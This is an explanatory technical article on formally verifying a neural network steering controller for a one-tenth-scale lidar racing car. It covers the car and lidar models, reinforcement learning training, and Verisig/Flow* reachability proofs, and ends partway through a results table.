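# Verifying a lidar-steered neural controller on an F1/10 racing car

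## The car, the task and what a closed-loop proof is

A neural network controller is a trained function that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its steering or motors. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and a slight change in its input can produce a very different output, so engineers hesitate to rely on one where a mistake could hurt someone. One response is closed-loop verification. Before the machine moves, engineers use a computer program to try to prove that the controller, machine and sensor, acting on one another over time, can never reach an unsafe state such as a collision.

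In *Case Study* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania applied the method to a small racing car that steers using only laser distance readings. They trained a series of small networks, attempted a proof for each, and then tested networks on the physical car, which crashed in some runs. Their work, called "the 2020 study" here, became a test problem for later verification tools.

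### The car and the hallway

The car is an F1/10, an open-source design for a one-tenth-scale self-driving car. In *F1/10*, O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues (2019) took the name from the car's scale and Formula 1. The community around the car began at the University of Pennsylvania in 2016. The name was later usually spelled F1TENTH, and the community now calls both itself and the car RoboRacer.

The lower half of the car is a commercial Traxxas racing chassis with four-wheel drive, steerable front wheels and a top speed of 40 mph. A plate above it carries an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 (a small computer with a graphics processor), cameras, a motion sensor and a lidar. The design has changed little since, and *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) still lists a Traxxas chassis, a Jetson computer and a lidar that scans in one plane.

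A lidar measures distance with laser light. A full scan on this car has 1081 rays, one every quarter of a degree, covering 135 degrees on each side of the car's heading. Each ray gives the distance to the first obstacle in its direction, or the maximum range if it meets none.

In the 2020 study, the car drives down a hallway and takes a 90-degree right turn into the next one. It starts in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, long enough to round the corner and get roughly halfway down the next hallway. It counts as safe if it never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues held the throttle constant to keep the model of the car's motion, and therefore the proof, manageable. This limits the car to about 2.4 metres per second, which is a jogging pace and a small fraction of the speed the chassis can reach.

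The network takes in a lidar scan and outputs a steering angle ten times a second. The car has no map or planned path, and it does not estimate its position. Engineers call this end-to-end driving. According to O'Kelly and colleagues, most self-driving cars in 2019 still used a chain of separate modules for perception, planning and control, partly because end-to-end systems are hard to verify.

### The network and its training

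Such a network consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The networks in the 2020 study use the hyperbolic tangent for f:

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

The tanh function is a smooth S-shaped curve that approaches −1 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive ones. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer takes the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before. The networks have two such layers of 64 or 128 neurons between input and output, and they take 21, 41 or 61 of the lidar's 1081 rays. Even the smallest has 5,633 weights and biases. The single output neuron also uses tanh, and its result is multiplied by 15, so the steering angle always lies between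 −15 and 15 degrees. Ivanov and colleagues did not use convolutional networks, which are easier to train on large inputs, because existing verification tools would have had to unroll every convolutional layer into a fully connected one with very many neurons.

The weights came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the network to collect more reward. The training took place in a simulated hallway, where each step without a crash earned ten points and a crash lost a hundred. Sharp steering outside the turns also lost points, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

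A high reward is evidence of how well the controller drove in its training runs, but it does not guarantee how the controller will drive from a starting position that none of those runs tried.

### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of proof about neural networks in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. The first kind covers the network h alone and shows that whenever an input y meets one condition, the output u = h(y) meets another. For example, it might show that the network steers left whenever the rays on the right are short. The second kind covers the whole loop and shows that if the car's state x at time zero is in a given set X₀, then x(t) is safe at every later time t. For the racing car, X₀ is the 20 cm strip and "safe" means at least 0.3 m from the walls.

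The isolated property covers a single pass through the network, not what the car does with the output. A network could steer left at every scan that calls for it and still drive the car into the wall, because the command comes too late at that speed or because one correction leaves the car at an angle that the next cannot undo. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) make the general point in their survey, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, that the behaviour of the whole system depends on the physics as much as on the network.

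One example from aviation is ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to help unmanned aircraft avoid other traffic. Its designers had a very large table of advisories, which a later proposal compressed by a factor of 1000 into a set of neural networks. Those networks became a standard test for verification methods, most of which checked isolated properties, such as whether the network orders a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whole encounters instead. It assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line, all of which favour the system. It still found encounters that end in a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. The networks belonged to an early prototype,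 so the result does not show that any system in service is unsafe, but it does show that checking isolated properties can miss dangerous encounters.

### Reachable sets and overapproximation

A toy version of the car shows how a closed-loop proof works. Suppose the car drives down a straight hallway and only its sideways offset p from the centre line matters. It starts anywhere from 10 cm left to 10 cm right of the line, so p lies in the interval [−10, 10]. At each time step the controller subtracts half the offset, so the new offset is p − 0.5p. After one step every possible offset is in [−5, 5], and after two steps in [−2.5, 2.5].

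These intervals are the reachable sets. Each contains every state the modelled car can be in at that time, from any allowed start. If offsets beyond 40 cm are unsafe, the toy car is safe from every allowed start, because no reachable set comes near that limit. No number of test runs could establish this, because there are infinitely many starting points.

For a car that a neural network steers, there is generally no way to compute the exact reachable set, so a program computes an overapproximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually more. A crude program might work out the range of each term separately. The offset p lies in [−10, 10] and the correction 0.5p lies in [−5, 5], so their difference lies in [−15, 15]. This interval is correct, since it contains the true interval [−5, 5], but it is too wide because the program treats the two terms as independent when both contain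 the same p. It therefore includes the impossible case of a car at the far right that steers further right. The computed interval grows by half with every step. After the fourth step it reaches about 51 cm either side of the centre line and crosses the limit, although every toy car is by then within 1 cm of the line.

One remedy is to cut the starting interval into slices and verify each separately. With slices 2 cm wide, even the crude method stays inside the limit for nine steps, compared with three for the uncut interval. Another remedy is to carry a Taylor model from step to step. It consists of a polynomial that approximates how each quantity depends on the starting position and a guaranteed bound on the polynomial's error. The seven-second run in the 2020 study has seventy control steps over which small errors can grow.

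The real car is also modeled as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches between sets of equations. Between two scans the car moves smoothly at a fixed steering angle, and then the network sets a new angle. The lidar adds more switches. A ray may hit the side wall until the car has moved or turned far enough for the ray to clear the corner. The ray then hits a wall of the next hallway, and a different formula gives its length. If the computed set of car states is so wide that the ray could hit either wall, the verifier has to follow both cases, which are called branches.

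Exact reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, which means no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it can reach an unsafe state. Verification tools therefore overapproximate, computing a set that contains every state the system can reach. If the computed set is safe, the system is too. If the set touches a wall, the car may be unsafe, or the computation may be too coarse, as with the toy car.

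A failed proof can be blamed on the controller only once someone finds an actual bad run. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found one for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gather speed for another. A controller is usually considered to have solved the task if its average reward over 100 trials is at least 90. They tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position, and divided the starting interval into thirteen slices. The proof succeeded on twelve slices and failed on the leftmost. They then found a run from the far end of that slice that scored 88, which showed that the controller was at fault.

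### From a few state inputs to a turning lidar

In Mountain Car, as was typical of early closed-loop proofs, the network received few inputs, only the car's position and velocity. The other case in the Verisig paper was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose model has six dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues proved that it would stay within 0.32 m of its planned path. In both cases the network's inputs were quantities that appear in the equations of motion. The network in a lidar-steered car receives lidar readings instead, so the proof also needs an observation model, a formula that gives each ray's reading from the car's position and heading.

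Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, had already verified a robot that uses lidar to navigate among polygonal obstacles. They divided the floor into regions within which each ray keeps hitting the same straight edge. Inside such a region the scan is an affine function of the robot's position (linear plus a constant), which suits the solvers they used. For 298 rays and obstacles with twelve corners in all, they computed 142,487 regions in under a minute and a half. Analysing the network across the regions is much harder. Every starting position the method declares safe is safe for the modelled robot, but the method may miss some safe positions. They tested it only on a computer, not on a physical robot.

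The affine formula applies only if the lidar's orientation never changes. Sun and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that slides sideways without rotating. They also assume that the robot's motion is linear. A car can satisfy neither condition, because it has to point roughly where it is going and its movement across the floor depends on the sine and cosine of its heading.

The length of a ray is the car's distance from the wall divided by the cosine of an angle that changes as the car turns. At one metre from the wall, a heading error of one degree changes the reading by a fraction of a millimetre if the ray meets the wall nearly head-on, but by about 27 cm if the ray slants 75 degrees away from head-on. Ivanov and colleagues single out rays nearly parallel to the wall as a difficulty, because a small uncertainty about the heading becomes a large uncertainty about the network's input.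 The network's output then changes the heading again, so the error affects the next reading.

As the car turns, its rays also sweep across the corners of the hallway. If its heading is uncertain, several rays could each hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to consider the combinations, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

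## Modelling the car, the hallway and the lidar

To prove anything about the whole loop, a verifier needs equations for the car and the sensor as well as for the network. Ivanov and colleagues wrote one set of equations for how the car moves at a given steering angle, and another for what the lidar reads from a given position and heading. They trained the networks in a simulation of these equations and later used the same equations in the proofs. A mistake in the equations would therefore affect both the training and the proofs, and would not show up in either.

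### How the car moves

The 2020 study uses a kinematic bicycle model, a standard choice for cars with front steering. It is a "bicycle" because it merges the two front wheels into one steerable wheel on the car's centre line and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel behind it. It is "kinematic" because the motion follows from the geometry of rolling wheels alone, with no forces, masses or tyre grip. The car's state consists of four numbers: its position x and y on the floor, its speed v and its heading θ. The inputs are the throttle u and the steering angle δ. With a dot for the rate of change, the equations are:

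ẋ = v cos(θ + β)

ẏ = v sin(θ + β)

v̇ = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h)

θ̇ = v cos(β) tan(δ) / (l_f + l_r)

β = arctan(l_r tan(δ) / (l_f + l_r))

The first two equations give the car's speed along each of the floor's two axes. The slip angle β is the angle between the direction the car's centre of mass is moving and the direction the car is pointing. It can be nonzero even when the car isn't skidding. In a turn, the rear wheel rolls where the car points and the front wheel rolls where it is steered, so the centre of mass, which lies between them, moves in a direction between the two.

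The third equation governs the speed. The car settles at a speed of c_m (u − c_h), and c_a determines how quickly it gets there. Ivanov and colleagues found c_a = 1.633, c_m = 0.2 and c_h = 4. The car therefore starts to move only when the throttle exceeds 4, and each unit above that adds 0.2 m/s to the settling speed. They fixed the throttle at 16, which gives a top speed of 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s. From a standing start, the modelled car reaches 1.9 m/s after one second and 2.3 m/s after two, and it covers about 15 m in a seven-second run.

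The speed equation does not depend on the car's position or steering angle, so with the throttle fixed, the modelled speed at any given moment is the same in every run. The verifier therefore has to track uncertainty only about position and heading.

The fourth equation gives the rate at which the car turns. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, l_f and l_r, are 0.225 m each, so the axles are 0.45 m apart. At top speed and the full 15 degrees of steering, the car turns about 82 degrees per second and follows a circle of radius 1.68 m. A 90-degree turn then takes 1.1 seconds, long enough for eleven steering commands.

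The fifth equation caused a practical problem, because most verification tools for hybrid systems do not support the arctangent. Ivanov and colleagues therefore set β to zero, which leaves:

ẋ = v cos(θ)

ẏ = v sin(θ)

θ̇ = v tan(δ) / (l_f + l_r)

They justified this by saying that the slip angle is fairly small at low speeds, and reported no significant loss in the model's ability to predict the car's motion. The neglected angle is 7.6 degrees at full steering, but the simplified equations are the exact kinematic equations for the middle of the rear axle, which always moves in the direction the car points. If the model's position is read as that point, the simplification moves the reference point back by 22.5 cm and does not add an error that grows during the run. Later work on the same problem kept the simplification, including Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling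 and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, and Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

### Is the model good enough at 2.4 metres per second?

A model that ignores forces can be accurate only while the tyres grip. Ivanov and colleagues rely on a textbook rule that the kinematic bicycle model tracks a car reasonably well below 5 m/s. Speed alone is a rough criterion, because a car can drive fast in a straight line without straining its tyres. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the model is valid while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5 μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration.

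In the tightest turn of the 2020 study, the sideways acceleration (speed squared divided by radius) is about 0.35 g, which meets the criterion if the friction coefficient μ is above 0.7. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a μ of about 1.05 for an F1Tenth car, which would put the limit at 0.52 g. The model therefore seems adequate on a floor with good grip, but the margin is not large. At 5 m/s, the same turn would require 1.5 g, so the textbook rule can only hold for gentler steering at that speed.

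Other papers use the kinematic equations only at low speeds. *Bridging Model Predictive Control* switches to a model with tyre forces above a speed of 0.5, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) switches at 1.5 m/s. The car in the 2020 study drives faster than both thresholds for most of its run. These thresholds do not show that the kinematic model is wrong at 2.4 m/s, because models with tyre forces typically divide by the forward speed and so break down near a standstill. They therefore need a kinematic model at low speeds, however well that model would do at higher ones.

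The constants come from system identification, in which engineers choose the values that make the equations reproduce a particular car's measured behaviour, so they apply only to that car. *Bridging Model Predictive Control* gives an axle spacing of only 0.33 m, and with that value the modelled car would turn in a circle of 1.23 m radius instead of 1.68 m.

The equations also allow only one trajectory for each starting state and sequence of steering angles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes an alternative called a differential inclusion, ẋ ∈ F(x), in which the rate of change may take any value in a set. The set can account for drag, friction or constants that engineers know only within bounds. The 2020 model does not include this uncertainty, although Ivanov and colleagues note that model validation techniques could provide worst-case error bounds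 for the car's motion.

### The hallway and the turn

The modelled track is a square of four hallways joined by right turns. According to Waite and colleagues, each hallway is 1.5 m wide and 20 m long. The car starts 9 m from the end wall.

The corner leaves little room. If the car turns from the centre line of the first hallway onto the centre line of the next at the full 15 degrees of steering, it follows a quarter circle that passes about 36 cm from the inner corner, only 6 cm more than the required 30 cm. At a steady 13 degrees, it passes at 25 cm and violates the safety property. A controller can gain some room by swinging towards the outer wall first, but it still has to start the turn at about the right moment, using only the lidar readings.

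### What the lidar reads

The model uses a shorter range and a lower scan rate than the lidar offers. A standard F1TENTH car carries a lidar with a range of 10 m that scans 40 times a second, according to *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024). Ivanov and colleagues found their unit's readings unreliable beyond 5 m, so they treated 5 m as the maximum. The controller takes a scan only ten times a second, and between scans the car can travel 24 cm and turn by 8 degrees.

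They also dropped the rearmost rays on both sides because of hardware problems with the same unit, keeping those between −115 and 115 degrees from the car's heading. That sector contains 921 of the 1081 rays. When a network uses 21 of them, neighbouring rays are 11.5 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 60 cm between them at a distance of 3 m.

The observation model has to determine which wall each ray hits and how far the ray travels to reach it. That distance is d / cos(a), where d is the car's perpendicular distance from the wall and a is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular.

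The wall a ray hits depends on the car's position, and Ivanov and colleagues divide the hallway into three regions by the number of walls the lidar can reach. At the starting position, for example, the end wall is out of range and the rays can reach only the two side walls. The turn, which they call Region 2, is the most complicated region, with four walls to consider. They write out the equations only for this region because the other two are special cases of it.

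The four walls in Region 2 are:

- the left wall of the first hallway, at distance d_l;
- the right wall of the first hallway, at distance d_r, which stops at the inner corner;
- the end wall, at distance d_t, which continues as the outer wall of the next hallway;
- the inner wall of the next hallway, at distance d_b, which starts at the inner corner and is slightly behind the car.

All four distances follow from the car's position. To find which wall a ray hits, the model first adds the ray's angle α, measured from the car's heading, to the heading θ. The sum φ = θ + α is the ray's direction in the hallway, where 0 degrees points at the end wall, 90 degrees at the left wall and −90 degrees to the right. If φ falls outside −180 to 180 degrees, the model adds or subtracts 360 degrees. It then compares φ with θ_l and θ_r, the directions from the car to the outer and inner corners.

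In this example, the car is in the turn, 0.75 m from the left wall and 1 m from the end wall, and has turned 20 degrees to the right. The outer corner is at θ_l = 36.9 degrees and the inner corner is at θ_r = −123.7 degrees. The right wall is 0.75 m away and the inner wall of the next hallway is 0.5 m away. The table gives the formula for each wall and one ray that hits it.

| Direction of the ray | Wall | Reading | Example |
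|---|---|---|---|
| φ ≤ θ_r | right wall | d_r / cos(90° + φ) | α = −115°, φ = −135°: 1.06 m |
| θ_r < φ ≤ −90° | inner wall of the next hallway | d_b / cos(180° + φ) | α = −80.5°, φ = −100.5°: 2.74 m |
| −90° < φ ≤ θ_l | end wall | d_t / cos(φ) | α = 0°, φ = −20°: 1.06 m |
| φ > θ_l | left wall | d_l / cos(90° − φ) | α = 69°, φ = 49°: 0.99 m |

In the October 2019 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues misprinted d_l as d_t in the last formula, and Waite and colleagues repeat the error.

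When the car is inside the turn, a ray's length changes smoothly as the ray sweeps across the inner corner, because the two walls meet there. Before the turn, the length can jump. For example, when the car is on the centre line, 1 m short of the inner corner, a ray that just touches the corner measures 1.25 m. If the car turns very slightly to the left, the same ray clears the corner, continues to the end wall and measures 3.13 m. Geng and colleagues note that small changes in the car's position can alter a scan dramatically, making it hard for a network alone to determine where the car is.

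### One ray in numbers

Even when a ray stays on the same wall, its reading can change sharply with a small change in angle. If the wall is 0.75 m to the side of the car, the reading at 80 degrees from the perpendicular is 0.75 / cos(80°) = 4.32 m. At 81 degrees it is 4.79 m, so one degree adds nearly half a metre, whereas the first degree away from the perpendicular adds about a tenth of a millimetre. At 82 degrees the wall is 5.39 m away along the ray, beyond the lidar's 5 m range, so the reading stays at 5 m.

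A driver program receives one scan at a time, with one number for each ray, but the verifier must account for every scan possible at a given moment. If the ray's angle is known only to be between 80 and 81 degrees from the perpendicular, the network's input for that ray is an interval from 4.32 to 4.79 m. Uncertainty about the car's position is also magnified, since at 80 degrees, moving the car 1 cm sideways changes the reading by almost 6 cm.

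Every scan on the straight includes rays that meet the walls at a shallow angle. When the car drives along the centre line, the rays 11.5 degrees to the left and right of its heading are 78.5 degrees from the perpendicular, and both read 3.76 m. If the car points one degree too far to the left, the left ray shortens to 3.47 m and the right ray lengthens to 4.12 m. When the heading is known only to within one degree either way, the verifier has to allow a range of 65 cm for each ray. It should also account for one ray lengthening as the other shortens. Otherwise it will include scans in which both are long or both are short, as they would be in a wider or narrower hallway.

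Taylor models, which are polynomial approximations with error bounds, can preserve such connections, but the formula is hard for them to approximate too. Increasing the angle from 79 to 80 degrees adds 39 cm to the reading, and increasing it from 80 to 81 adds 48 cm, so the curve bends sharply where it is steepest. A straight-line approximation that is exact at 80 degrees is off by 5 cm at 81. A higher-order polynomial fits better but takes more computation.

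The heading becomes uncertain even if every run starts with the same heading, because cars that start at different points in the strip receive different scans and steer differently.

### Training the network

Reinforcement learning suits this task because training does not require the equations. Ivanov and colleagues used two algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and a later refinement of it, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3).

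Both algorithms estimate the Q function, which gives the greatest total reward the car can expect from then on if it takes a given action in a given state. A program with a good estimate of Q could drive by picking the action with the highest value. This is easy in a video game with a handful of possible moves, because the program can compare them all. But a steering angle can take any value between −15 and 15 degrees, so the program cannot compare every option.

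DDPG solves this with two networks. The critic learns to estimate Q using the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, usually with a small discount for later rewards. The actor takes the lidar scan and outputs a steering angle. During training, the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights so that its steering angles receive higher estimates from the critic. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the actor becomes the controller that appears in the proof.

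DDPG's weakness is that the actor learns to exploit the critic's mistakes. If the critic overrates hard left turns in some part of the hallway, the actor will learn to make them. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which makes the actor less likely to learn an overrated action. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, so the critics' estimates have time to settle. Ivanov and colleagues tried a third approach, based on normalised advantage functions, but could not train good controllers with it.

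Training can produce quite different networks from the same settings, so the researchers trained three networks for each combination of algorithm and network size with 21 lidar rays, twelve in all. They added four TD3 networks, one of each size with 41 rays and one of each size with 61. To prepare the controllers for the physical car, they varied the starting conditions and added noise to the simulated measurements, both common practice when moving a controller from simulation to hardware.

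The reward for each step without a crash was

r = 10 − 0.05 δ²

with δ in degrees. Steering at 5 degrees earned 8.75 points, at 10 degrees 5, and at the full 15 degrees the car lost 1.25 points. The penalty depends on the size of the angle and not on how quickly it changes, but a network that swings between hard left and hard right pays it at every step.

Smooth steering makes the proof easier because a narrow range of possible scans then leads to a narrow range of steering angles, which keeps the computed set of car states small. If the network's steering changes abruptly with small changes in the scan, the same range of scans leads to widely different paths, which the verifier has to cover with one large set.

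Ivanov and colleagues switched off the steering penalty in turns to keep training from getting stuck in a local optimum, a way of driving that no small change improves. This risk is plausible because a turn at full steering takes eleven steps and would incur a penalty of about 124 points, more than the 100 points for hitting the wall.

The 15-degree limit on the steering angle also helps the proof, because the heading cannot change by more than about 8 degrees before the next command, however uncertain the scan is.

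### What the model assumes

The equations describe a simpler world than a real hallway. A proof based on them applies to the physical car only as far as these assumptions hold:

- The tyres never slide sideways, and the car moves exactly where it points.
- The identified constants are exact and do not change during a run, so a throttle of 16 always produces the same speeds.
- The network computes its command without delay, and the front wheels reach the commanded angle at once and hold it for a tenth of a second.
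- The car may start anywhere in the 20 cm strip, but its initial heading, its initial speed and its distance from the end wall each have a single known value.
- The car is a point and the lidar sits at that point. The safety distance of 0.3 m has to allow for the car's body.
- The walls are straight, meet at right angles and stand exactly where the model puts them, and there is nothing else in the hallway.
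- All the rays in a scan come from the same instant.
- Every ray that meets a wall within 5 m returns the exact distance to it, whatever the wall is made of and however shallow the angle. Every other ray returns 5 m.

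## The 2020 Verisig proofs of collision freedom

Ivanov and colleagues attempted the proofs with Verisig, a program they had written for machines with neural network controllers. It succeeded for ten of the twelve networks with 21 lidar rays. With 41 rays it almost completed the proof for one network and failed on another, and with 61 rays it completed none.

### The safety property

The property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 m from each wall for the first 7 seconds, from any starting offset of up to 0.1 m to either side of the centre line. The hallway is 1.5 m wide, so the car starts at least 0.65 m from the nearer side wall and can drift 0.35 m out of the starting strip before it violates the property. The requirement applies at every instant, including between steering commands.

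Only the sideways offset varies, so the proof does not cover a car that starts on the centre line but points two degrees to the left. The proof also covers only right turns. A left turn produces a mirrored scan, and the network might not mirror its steering in response.

The proof also does not extend to the next corner. The car ends the run at full speed, with an offset and heading that depend on how it took the turn. Reusing the proof would require all these final states to lie within the set of allowed starting states, but that set is a strip with a single heading and a single speed, which is too narrow to contain them. Ivanov and colleagues suggest an assume-guarantee approach as future work. It would prove each stretch of track safe under an assumption about how the car enters it, and prove that the car leaves in a state that satisfies the assumption for the next stretch.

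### Turning a network into a hybrid system

The tools that already existed for computing the reachable sets of hybrid systems take differential equations and rules for switching between them, but have no built-in way to handle a neural network. Verisig's original method rewrites the network as such equations and rules.

It relies on a property of the tanh function, whose slope depends only on its own value:

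d tanh(z)/dz = 1 − tanh²(z)

Here z is the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs, including the bias. Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time τ that runs from 0 to 1, and define g(τ) = tanh(τz). This function solves the differential equation

dg/dτ = z(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0

and at τ = 1 it equals tanh(z), the neuron's output. The sigmoid, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, solves dg/dτ = z·g(1 − g) from a starting value of 0.5.

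For example, a neuron might have two inputs, the rays 11.5 degrees to the left and right of the car's heading, with both weights equal to 0.5 and a bias of −3.5, so that z is the average of the two readings minus 3.5. When the car is on the centre line and points straight down the hallway, both rays read 3.76 m and z is 0.26. Then g starts at 0 and grows at an initial rate of 0.26, which falls slightly as g increases. It reaches 0.129 at τ = 0.5 and tanh(0.26) = 0.254 at τ = 1.

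This is a roundabout way to compute tanh for a single value of z, but it helps when z can take a range of values, because a reachability tool can then follow all the resulting curves at once and return every possible output of the neuron.

A network becomes a hybrid system in which each layer is a mode, meaning one set of differential equations. In the first mode, all the neurons of the first layer evolve together from τ = 0 to τ = 1. When the system then switches to the second mode, it computes the second layer's weighted sums from the first layer's outputs and resets the artificial clock and the neurons' values to zero. Each neuron needs two variables, one for g and one for z. All layers use the same variables, so a network with 64 neurons per layer needs 128, however many layers it has.

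This translation is exact. For any set of inputs, the hybrid system's reachable outputs are the same as the network's possible outputs. Errors arise only when a tool computes the reachable sets.

Verisig then joins the network to the equations for the car and the lidar. Every tenth of a second, the combined system switches from driving to the lidar formulas, passes through the network's modes and returns to driving with a new steering angle, without any physical time passing.

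Verisig is a translator written in Python. The user supplies the network, the hybrid system for the machine, the transitions that connect the two, and the property to prove (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019, *Demo*). Verisig writes a model file from these, and a separate program, Flow*, does the computing. Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan presented Flow* in 2013 as a general tool for nonlinear hybrid systems. Ivanov and colleagues chose it because it could handle a few hundred variables. They could not encode the lidar model in the other tools then available for neural network controllers.

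### How Flow* computes with sets

Flow* represents sets with Taylor models. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the standard definition. A Taylor model of order j for a function f over a domain D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial of degree at most j and I is an interval called the remainder. The pair must meet two conditions:

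- at the centre of D, the polynomial p has the same value as f and the same derivatives up to order j;
- for every x in D, the difference f(x) − p(x) lies in I.

The two rays of the example neuron show what such a model looks like. Suppose the car is on the centre line, but its heading is known only to within one degree. Let h be the heading error in degrees, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). With rounded coefficients, and a remainder wide enough to cover the rounding, the two readings in metres are:

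left ray: 3.76 + 0.32h, with remainder [0, 0.04]

right ray: 3.76 − 0.32h, with remainder [0, 0.04]

To add two Taylor models, Flow* adds the polynomials and adds the remainders:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)

When the two rays are added, the terms in h cancel because one ray lengthens as the other shortens. The sum is 7.52 with remainder [0, 0.08]. The neuron's z is half the sum minus 3.5, so it lies between 0.26 and 0.30. The true range is 0.26 to 0.29. If a program kept only an interval for each ray, from 3.47 to 4.12 m, its range for z would be −0.03 to 0.62, and its range for the neuron's output would be −0.03 to 0.55 instead of 0.25 to 0.29.

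Giving each lidar ray its own interval discards the connection between the rays, and this loss is severe in a network with many inputs. In their 2020 journal article, Ivanov and colleagues rule out an alternative method for the racing car for this reason. The method bounds tanh with about a hundred straight pieces and passes the result to an optimisation program, but it takes a separate interval for each input.

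Multiplication is harder on the remainder:

(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂)

Int(p) is an interval that contains every value of p over the domain. For the two rays, the product of the polynomials is 14.14 − 0.10h², and both Int(p₁) and Int(p₂) are [3.44, 4.08]. The product's remainder is [0, 0.33], about eight times as wide as either ray's. The Taylor model still gives a range of 14.0 to 14.5, much narrower than the 12.0 to 16.9 obtained by multiplying the two intervals.

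The neuron's equation contains the product z(1 − g²), so Flow* needs both operations to solve it. It uses Picard iteration, which inserts a guess for g into the right-hand side, integrates, and takes the result as the next guess. Starting from g = 0, the first round gives zτ and the second gives zτ − z³τ³/3. For z = 0.26 and τ = 1, the second guess is 0.2541, and the exact value is 0.2543. Flow* then finds a remainder guaranteed to contain the difference between the guess and the exact solution. It solves the car's equations of motion the same way, in short time steps, so the computed sets cover every moment between steering commands.

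In the car's proof, the only initial uncertainty is the sideways offset. The polynomials for position, heading, ray lengths and neuron outputs therefore all describe how these quantities depend on that offset. Because Verisig treats the network and the car as one hybrid system, it preserves this dependence through the network and back into the car's motion.

Remainders carry no such information, so they never cancel. If Flow* subtracts a quantity from itself, the polynomials vanish but the remainder doubles in width. Over the run's seventy control steps, the remainders can grow until the Taylor models are little better than plain intervals. Large weights speed up this growth because they multiply the remainder of every input. Partly for this reason, Ivanov and colleagues limited the size of the weights when training the Mountain Car network.

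### Branches and slices

A branch arises when, during a scan, a lidar ray hits the end wall for cars from one end of the starting interval but still hits the left wall for cars from the other end. Flow* then splits the set in two, restricting each part to the starting offsets for which its case is possible. The parts overlap slightly because the remainders leave some offsets undecided. Flow* must then carry each part separately through the network and the rest of the run.

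Either branch may split again at a later scan. During the turn, the outer corner moves from almost straight ahead of the car to behind it on the left, crossing every ray on that side. The inner corner does the same on the right. With 21 rays, ten lie on each side of the central ray, so there are about twenty crossings. With 41 rays there are about forty, and with 61 about sixty. If each crossing split every existing branch in two, twenty crossings would produce more than a million branches.

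In practice most crossings cause no split. The car scans only every tenth of a second, and a split occurs only if the computed set straddles the corner during a scan. This happens less often when the set is narrower.

This is one reason for cutting the starting interval into slices. The other is that a polynomial fits better over a short interval, which keeps the remainders small. In the *Demo* paper, Ivanov and colleagues describe the splitting as the most laborious part of using Verisig, because the user has to find a workable slice width by trial and error. A run fails or branches needlessly if its slice is too wide, but making the slices too narrow requires a prohibitive number of runs.

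For the racing car, the researchers began with forty slices, each 0.5 cm wide. If the proof failed, they tried a hundred slices of 0.2 cm and then two hundred of 0.1 cm. They gave up on a network if verifying the 0.1 cm slices took more than ten hours.

### Which networks Verisig verified

The table shows the published results. Times and branch counts are averages per slice. The last column is the average time multiplied by the number of slices, in hours on a single processor core. DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms.

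| Training | Neurons per layer | Rays | Network | Slice width | Time on network (s) | Total time (s) | Branches | Core-hours for the strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 355 | 4,126 | 1.32 | 115 |
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 437 | 5,652 | 1.98 | 63 |
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 3 | not finished | – | – | – | – |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 2,929 | 16,758 | 2.13 | 466 |
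| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 | 0.2 cm | 2,744 | 16,308 | 1.48 | 453 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 3 | not finished | – | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 553 | 4,731 | 2.20 | 53 |
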